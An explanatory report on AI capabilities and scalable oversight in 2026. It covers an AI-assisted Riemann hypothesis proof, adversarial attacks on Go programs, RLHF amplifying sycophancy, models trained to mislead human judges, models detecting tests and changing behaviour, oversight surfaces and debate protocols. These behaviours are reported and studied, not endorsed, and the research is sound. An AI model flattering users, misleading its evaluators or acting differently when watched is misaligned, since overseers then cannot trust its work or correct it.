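The verified proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to zeta, but not for wider classes. One of OpenAI's October claims, that zeta has no zeros with real part above 7/8, follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so it is true whether or not OpenAI's own argument for it works.

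No person has yet understood the whole proof. Alpöge did not release an ordinary paper, and at first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. He later admitted this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at about 60,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called releasing a proof that one does not fully understand "frankly completely outrageous".

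The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but has not said whether it will award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute calls the announcement historic but expects reaching a rigorous human understanding to be arduous.

It is harder to check how much of the proof was Claude's work, because the main account is Alpöge's own. In the note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and *Claude-Assisted Proof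 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that the company floated on the stock market that same week. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with his description of who did what, though it doesn't weaken the Lean checks.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. He is probably right about finding proofs, since OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that models can also find them with little steering. The evidence is weaker for other parts of mathematics. Alpöge chose the problem and the initial approach, and mathematicians still lack a full explanation they can learn from.

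### Persuasion and software

General models also beat experts at some kinds of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

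Debate champions and canvassers are much harder to beat than ordinary members of the public. The canvassers are probably the more informative comparison, because they persuade strangers to give money for a living, while debate champions train to impress judges under formal rules. Donations also measure what people do, which may differ from the opinions they report in a questionnaire.

The results don't show that AI is more persuasive than every human. An AI could raise three times as much as professional canvassers on average and still raise less than the best human fundraiser. A short appeal for a good cause is also different from winning someone's trust over several years, as a politician or con artist might.

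Genewein and colleagues give two examples from software in 2026. AI translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give users privileges they should not have, and drafted fixes. Nobody gave a team of programmers the same tasks for comparison, but most teams would probably have needed far longer.

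### Open-ended research and long tasks

Descriptions of what AI can't do go out of date quickly. Thezvi reports that, in July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Nevertheless, there is direct evidence of some weaknesses.

AI is not yet beyond human level in research judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

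Two cases are a small sample, and the authors may have favoured their own way of answering the questions. A stronger test would mix the agents' papers with papers by researchers given the same questions, and have judges assess them without knowing which were which. But the finding fits a wider pattern in which AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in only 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

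1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

An unreliable model becomes a very reliable system when it can attempt a proof many times and the proof checker Lean can pick out a correct attempt. Without an automatic check, if a model writes 100 research papers and five are good, somebody has to read all 100 to find them. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so extra attempts help less than independent ones would, but automatic checking still gives mathematics and programming a large advantage.

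Reliability over long tasks is another weakness. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In late 2025, METR estimated this horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon was 27 minutes.

METR assumes that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer. One can write its curve as

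P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success declines. The two estimates for Opus 4.5 give k ≈ 0.58.

| Required chance of success | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation and could be far off, partly because a few faulty test tasks can make a model look unreliable even on short tasks. But the gap between the first two rows matters for anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. If a job consists of ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, the model gets the whole job right only about 11% of the time unless someone corrects its errors.

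Horizons have grown quickly since then. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably. People fail at long tasks too, so a model does not need perfect reliability to match them.

### How amateurs can beat superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any professional, but it has an exploitable weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program purely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

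The trick relies on the rule that players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The attacker makes a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. A beginner might notice the danger, but KataGo had probably seen very few such positions in training, because strong players have no reason to create them.

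People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three ways to repair the weakness. Each defence stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Share of games won by the new attacker |
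| --- | --- |
| Train KataGo on examples of the trick | 91% |
| Alternate between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds | 81% |
| Build a Go program on a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring. The defenders had learned particular examples but not the general principle, which a person can grasp after one explanation.

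Such a problem should be easy to fix in Go, since the rules are simple and a program can play millions of practice games. The failure of these defences therefore suggests that even a very capable system's worst-case performance can remain far below its average. Testing against ordinary opponents may not reveal the gap, because few of them would know the trick.

This matters less for a mathematical proof, because Lean checks the particular proof a model produces. A model could fail on 99 problems out of 100 without casting doubt on the one it solved. But a system that controls a power grid or defends a computer network has to cope with whatever happens, including attacks by people looking for its weakest point.

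### Which definitions current systems meet

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Where they fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow superhuman system | Yes, in Go and protein structure | Go programs lose to specially trained opponents |
| AGI, in the sense of a typical person's level on most cognitive tasks | Arguably, for short tasks | Long tasks without supervision |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | Research judgment, among other activities |
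| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | The advantage doesn't extend to virtually all domains |
| Morris and colleagues' ASI | No | No evidence that one system beats every person at most non-physical tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | No | Breadth and reliability |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Sets no threshold | Nobody has measured it |

The answer for AGI depends on which tasks are included. A general model probably does better than the median adult on most written questions that take a few minutes, such as explaining a contract or correcting a program. The answer is less clear if the tasks also include running a small business for a year. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 as Emerging, their lowest level for general systems, but today's models are far more capable.

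Mathematics comes closest to meeting the highest standard, set by Genewein and colleagues. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, while mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. But this doesn't quite show that Claude would beat 20,000 coordinated experts working for ten years. Those experts' combined work would equal that of about 1,200 people working full-time on the hypothesis since 1859, which is surely more effort than it ever received. Claude also had a skilled mathematician guiding it, and Genewein and colleagues require a system to win reliably across almost everything people do.

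## Why would a more capable system be harder to oversee?

A more capable AI system is harder to oversee because it can produce more work than people have time to check, and work that they couldn't judge even with enough time. Developers rely on human judgement during training to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and people rely on it after release to catch mistakes. If people can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good, and errors go unnoticed after release. The problem is much smaller where an automatic check can replace human judgement, as with formal proofs.

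### Training on judgements that may be wrong

Training on human feedback rewards the answers raters approve of, so it depends on how well raters can judge quality. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), when a model knows more than its raters, they may mark down a correct answer because they don't understand it, or mark up a wrong one because it looks convincing.

Raters may also miss a difference altogether. Suppose that answer A is much better than answer B, that every rater who notices this picks A, and that the rest choose at random. If 90% notice, A wins 95% of the comparisons, and the usual formula scores it 2.9 points above B. If only 20% notice, A wins 60% and scores 0.4 points above B. The answers are the same in both cases, but the training signal is about a seventh as strong in the second. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues more generally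 that a weak preference may mean that raters lacked the information to tell two answers apart, rather than that the answers are equally good.

A weak signal mostly wastes effort, while a biased one pushes the model in the wrong direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief.) In a simplified version of their formula, a model gives a sycophantic answer with probability p, and the reward model scores such answers d points above honest ones. After training of strength β, the probability becomes

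p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

If d = 1, raters prefer the sycophantic answer 73% of the time. With p = 10%, the model then gives that answer 23% of the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 3. A moderate bias among raters has turned an occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour. The effect is small if the model almost never gives such answers to begin with, because training then has little to amplify.

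OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. User approval was clearly a poor guide to quality in this case, but the model was not too clever for people to judge, since OpenAI could see the problem by the end of the first weekend.

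An experiment with harder material is more relevant to the worry about capable systems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the share of programs the judges approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

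The question-answering results were similar. In one version, approval rose by 9.4 points, while correctness fell by 1.8 points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. In another, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, since each question had only two possible answers.

This result is more worrying than a demonstration in which researchers train a model to deceive, because nobody had tried to make these models misleading. But the models were tiny by today's standards, and the judges had little time. The programming reward was also artificial, since a program earned it by passing two simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as they agreed with each other. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce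 the effect, but not how large the effect is in current models, which developers train with many other signals.

Developers can replace hurried human raters with AI raters, but having more time doesn't guarantee good judgement. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), AI judges compared sections of research papers written by human experts with a model's versions, and preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the setup. The judges were wrong only where the experts wrote better, which is likely on average but not certain for every section. Tuning the marking criteria on expert writing reversed the preference, so people were still needed to set the standard.

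### Volume and comprehension

Suppose that an AI system makes 1,000 changes a day to a company's software. A reviewer has time to check 50 of them and catches 80% of the serious faults in what she reads. If she picks changes at random, then

share of all faults caught = share of changes reviewed × share of faults recognised

| Situation | Changes reviewed | Faults recognised in reviewed work | All faults caught |
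| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer, work she can follow | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Twenty reviewers, work they can follow | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Twenty reviewers, work they can barely follow | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| One reviewer, work she can barely follow | 5% | 20% | 1% |

The amount of work to review depends mostly on the system's speed, and an employer can manage it by hiring more reviewers or slowing the system down. How well reviewers understand the work depends on how advanced it is. If they can recognise only 20% of the faults they see, they will miss the other 80% even if they read every change.

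More reviewers could help check difficult work if they missed different things. If each reviewer independently caught 20% of faults, two would catch 36% and ten would catch 89%. But reviewers with similar training tend to be puzzled by the same things, and if nobody understands a design, a tenth review may add almost nothing to the first.

Reviewers can also catch more faults by choosing what to read. If a warning system could select 50 changes for a single reviewer that contained half of the day's serious faults, she would catch 40% of the day's total instead of 4%. This works well against volume but less well against poor comprehension, because she still has to recognise a fault when she reads it.

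*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how a growing volume of code changes affected review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer finished. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

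The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. The company now made 310 changes for every 100 it had made before, so these percentages imply that people commented on about 65 changes, up from 39. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but now approved twice as many without comment.

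Quality didn't visibly suffer. The company undid about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old human review had caught little, or the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it. Faults may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or maintainability. They studied one firm, which was unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it. The findings are good evidence that a high volume of changes can reduce human review, but little evidence of whether reviewers understood what they read.

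Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people's judgement more directly. They gave online raters 3,957 questions that involved tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan, a false claim or a deceptive answer. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an AI model. The questions came from sets that had proved difficult for AI models, and the raters weren't specialists, so these figures don't describe oversight in general.

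On 12.7% of the questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so human judgement still added something the model lacked. That judgement proved hard to use, though. On the questions the model got wrong, raters who saw its candidate answers with explanations were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters who didn't see them. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that help from an AI system can make its overseers repeat its mistakes.

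### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching. Checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication, whether a child or a supercomputer found the numbers. If all work were this much easier to check than to do, a large gap in ability between overseer and system would hardly matter.

A small program such as Lean's kernel can check every step of a formal proof, even an enormously long one, and the check doesn't require understanding why the proof works. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes AI agents that translate research papers into Lean, treats the formal version of a proof found by AI as the real guarantee that it is correct.

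Proofs in ordinary prose take far more work to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) gave ten research problems to four AI systems and had at least two experts referee each of the 39 solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) examined 16 of these solutions, after leaving out one system whose proofs were full of errors. Only three were correct, and the referees had found 24 separate errors in the other 13.

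Greater ability can make oversight easier. If a model can write a proof only in prose, experts have to check it. A more capable model can also translate its proof into Lean, as OpenAI's model did for the ten results the company announced in August 2026.

A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) Here are three ways to write the theorem in Lean, put into words:

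- If the set contains at least one point, then some point x in it has a value at least as high as every other point's. This is the intended theorem.
- The same statement without the condition that the set contains a point is false, because an empty set has no highest point.
- For every point y, some point x has a value at least as high as y's. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and it has nothing to do with maxima.

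The false version is less dangerous than it looks, because Lean won't accept a proof of it. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to write statistical theory in Lean, reports three such statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. The AI agent kept leaving gaps in its proofs and restructuring them until a person found counterexamples to the statements. Lean does accept a proof of the trivial version, so only someone who compares the code with the intended theorem will notice that it proves nothing of interest.

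This comparison can be difficult even for experts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, calls it "notoriously difficult" to state a problem correctly without also proving it. Sometimes the original wording is flawed. Repeated attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led mathematicians to refine the problem itself.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, add that the theorem in the code may differ from the theorem in the paper, which may in turn differ from the achievement a company advertises. They examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results and found no confirmed serious error in any main result, though one reviewer thought parts of one proof were too compressed to check fully. Human review also produced a false alarm when an early audit objected to a formula that had lost a bar during text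 extraction from the PDF. Checking the original page resolved the objection. Even so, reading a one-page statement carefully is much less work than reading thousands of pages of proof.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, but much of it allows some kind of check.

| Work | How someone can check it | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | A small program checks every step | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
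| Computer program | Run it on test cases | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Mathematical proof in prose | Experts read it, often for days | Subtle errors |
| Daily weather forecasts | Compare a few months of them with the weather | Rare events |
| New drug | Run a clinical trial, often for years | Rare or delayed side effects |
| Commercial contract | Lawyers read it | Clauses that matter only in an unusual dispute |
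| Ten-year economic plan | Check the arithmetic, the sources and the early forecasts | Whether the plan as a whole is good |

Programs are easier to check than most things, but the tests have to be good. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues wrote about two simple tests for each, while the problems came with an average of 34 tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that automatic checks are reliable only if their specification and coverage are sound. It also reports that accepting wrong answers generally does more damage in training than rejecting right ones. This makes sense because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, which is worse than missing a chance to reinforce a right one.

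The economic plan is the hardest to judge because the evidence comes ten years later, after the government has carried it out. Even then, nobody can observe how the economy would have done under another plan, so poor growth may be due to the plan, a war or a bad harvest. People can and should check parts of the plan in advance, but it could still neglect something important even if every part is sound.

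Without an outside check, the ability to judge work may also depend on the ability to do it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on problems it could fix only after a user's feedback than on problems it could fix by itself. Some of the problems that needed feedback may have been harder for anyone to judge, and people may differ from models. But the result fits ordinary experience. Although patients can tell whether a headache has gone, they can't tell whether a surgeon chose the best operation.

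### Oversight methods in 2026

Overseers can examine more than a system's finished work. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026, summarises a study based on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. It identifies four "oversight surfaces", or places where an overseer can look for signs of trouble.

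| Surface | What an overseer can examine | What makes it useful today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal activations | The numbers a model computes on the way to an answer | People can partly interpret them |
| Chain of thought | The text a model writes while it works on a problem | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text |
| External actions | What the system does, such as running code or sending messages | Many harmful actions are recognisable as harmful |
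| Communication between agents | The messages AI systems send each other | The messages are mostly in text |

UK AISI concludes that existing methods "largely work well" for today's systems. Taylor, the study's lead author, was less positive in a personal comment on the forum LessWrong, calling current oversight "Not great, not terrible". He thinks people can usually catch an AI system that deliberately misbehaves. But the assessment describes the models of early 2026, and two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

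*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is more pessimistic about the future. It lists more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and concludes that the foundations of current methods are likely to erode unless developers act. These methods depend on features of today's models that future models may not share, such as reasoning in text that people can read. Already, the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes test results harder to trust.

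These losses would mainly make a system's reasoning harder to understand. The amount of text is manageable because AI systems already help to read other models' chains of thought, but extra readers couldn't help if the text disappeared. An overseer would then have to infer a system's reasons from its actions or its internal numbers, and Taylor and colleagues don't consider the methods for reading those numbers mature enough to make up for the loss.

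The experts disagreed about how serious this is. Part of the disagreement is over whether models that reason entirely in their internal state will replace those that reason in text. They also disagreed about whether it is enough to watch what a system does and block or reverse suspicious actions. If that is enough, developers can release a system without being sure of its aims; otherwise they need much stronger evidence of alignment beforehand.

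That evidence is disputed. Developers often test alignment with honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, and the experts disagreed about how much a model's behavior in them reveals. They also disagreed about training models to be honest and to make their reasoning more transparent, because a model might learn to do so in training but not in real use. Better experiments could narrow both disagreements, for example by comparing how a model behaves in staged situations and in real ones that look the same to it.

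Taylor notes that the study's ratings of likelihood and severity apply to the period before AI fully automates AI research, not to substantially superhuman systems. The study also considers whether people can detect bad behaviour in a model, while scalable oversight, which includes proposals such as debate between AI systems, has the more demanding aim of supervising the training of systems that surpass their judges.

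Developers who penalise a model for suspicious-looking reasoning may get reasoning that looks better without better behaviour, just as Wen and colleagues got more convincing programs that were barely more correct. The study therefore recommends that developers leave their most informative sources of evidence out of training, so that overseers have at least some evidence that the model hasn't been trained to make look good.

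## Can weaker judges supervise stronger systems?

Weaker judges can supervise stronger systems on some tasks, mostly those that can be broken into pieces the judge can check. In debate, the most studied form of scalable oversight, two equally capable AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. Experiments in 2026 found modest gains from debate, but none involved a gap in ability as large as the one between people and a superintelligence.

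### Halving the disagreement

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so training on the verdicts rewards each system for finding flaws in the other's case.

Suppose systems A and B disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge does not have time to add them up. A gives the total as 50,007. The true total is 50,000, and B objects.

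1. A has to state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to 50,007.
2. Since A's total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. B has worked out the true sums and names a wrong half, which leaves 512 numbers in dispute.
3. They do the same with that half, which leaves 256 numbers, then 128, and so on.
4. After ten rounds a single number is left. A has given it as 56, but the judge looks at the list and finds 49.

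The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of about a trillion numbers would take forty rounds. If A's total had been right, A could have given true sums in every round and won when the judge looked up the entry, so A's best strategy is to give the right total from the start. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below an enormous number.

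A debate can be much shorter than the full argument because it follows only one branch. A novice at Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but if two champions play on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out the limits of this approach. Their judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is some statement x", and ∀y means "for every reply y".

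| What the judge does | Formula | Class of questions it can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers the question directly | H(q) | P |
| Checks an answer from one system | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Checks an answer after one hostile reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Judges a debate whose number of turns can grow polynomially | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so took exponential time. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but most theorists think it is much larger. If so, a judge of fixed ability could supervise systems that solve much harder problems than the judge can.

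The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies H correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy. For real debates they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can test. In their first experiment, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest system and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without this requirement, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

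### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

B can expose A's error in the sum because B can add up each half as easily as A can. In other disputes, B may be able to tell that there is an error but not where it is. Suppose A supports a false conclusion with 100 claims that all have to be true, and one of them is false. B has good evidence that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one claim is too, but testing any single claim would take years of computation. If B attacks a claim at random, it has a 99% chance of picking a true one and losing.

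This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, and A need not know where the flaw is either. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators could get correct answers from experts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation emerged naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020, and they think training could drift towards it in some settings.

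An earlier proposal avoids the problem by making A write out the whole argument. B then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with little more computation than solving the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

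One example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. A has to leave out studies with clear flaws, and estimates that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If B disputes the estimate, the organisers ask a sample of people about that study. A wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%, and B wins otherwise.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- There is a complete argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.
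- Both debaters can accurately predict what people would conclude about any step.
- A small change in people's answers changes the conclusion by at most K times as much, where K is small.

The third assumption rules out a lot. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being right, and people's chance of endorsing each step falls from 100% to 99.9%. If their answers are independent, the chance that they endorse all 1,000 falls from 100% to 37%. That drop is about 630 times the drop for each step, so K is at least 630. The number of human judgements grows with K², which is about 400,000 here, so having people read all 1,000 steps would take less work.

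The number of judgements doesn't grow with the argument, but it can still be large. Even if K is 1, the constants in the published protocol would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version would surely need far fewer judgements. The guarantee is also modest, since the honest side wins only 60% of the time, though a majority verdict over about 130 independent debates would raise this to 99%.

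Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 version, doesn't need a complete written argument. A, now the prover, breaks its conclusion into claims, and B, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. A then picks one of these probabilities and has to argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

B can therefore rate every claim as 99% likely to be true without finding the false one among the hundred. That is the right estimate if B has reason to think one claim is false but can't tell which. A can beat these estimates on average only by identifying the false claim, so A loses if it has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find it either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can produce such estimates with computation comparable to A's.

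The protocol is safer because it also rejects some good arguments. If all 100 claims were true but nobody could verify any of them, the debate would look almost the same, so A would lose that one too. An honest prover can only be sure of winning with a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. For example, A could defend a piece of software with enough tests that the case holds up even if B doubts each one a little. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem until three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

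These proofs depend on the two debaters being about equally able and on the judge getting the last small step right. How much more able the debaters are than the judge hardly matters.

### Debate with human and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 507 people to find out how often real judges get that last step right (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Other judges instead took part in a consultancy, where a single model argued for one statement and answered their questions.

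| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

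Debate helped people, but 57.6% is a low score when random guessing would give 50%. The debate group also started below 50%, so guessing at random after reading would have produced just over half of its gain. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, samples small enough that the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Weighted voting did better. It combines several people's verdicts after a debate and counts the confident ones more heavily. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the sample. Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results from judgements they had already collected, which makes them weaker evidence than a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves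 did not help.

The results for AI judges are more mixed than the title suggests, since GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Most of the larger models were also far more accurate than people, both before and after the debate. Their training data probably included the relevant facts, which left little for a debate to add. When the experimenters told half the judges to start from a true belief and half from a false one, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but the accuracy of several other models hardly changed.

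Using more AI judges didn't solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7%. In panels that mixed different models, lone dissenters were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got better results from AI judges. In their version of debate, a proposer solves a problem, a critic (another instance of the same model) agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compared debate with consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. Their score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it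 identifies wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, could be chance |
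| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, could be chance |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. The first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap, but only the Qwen pair benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

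In the successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

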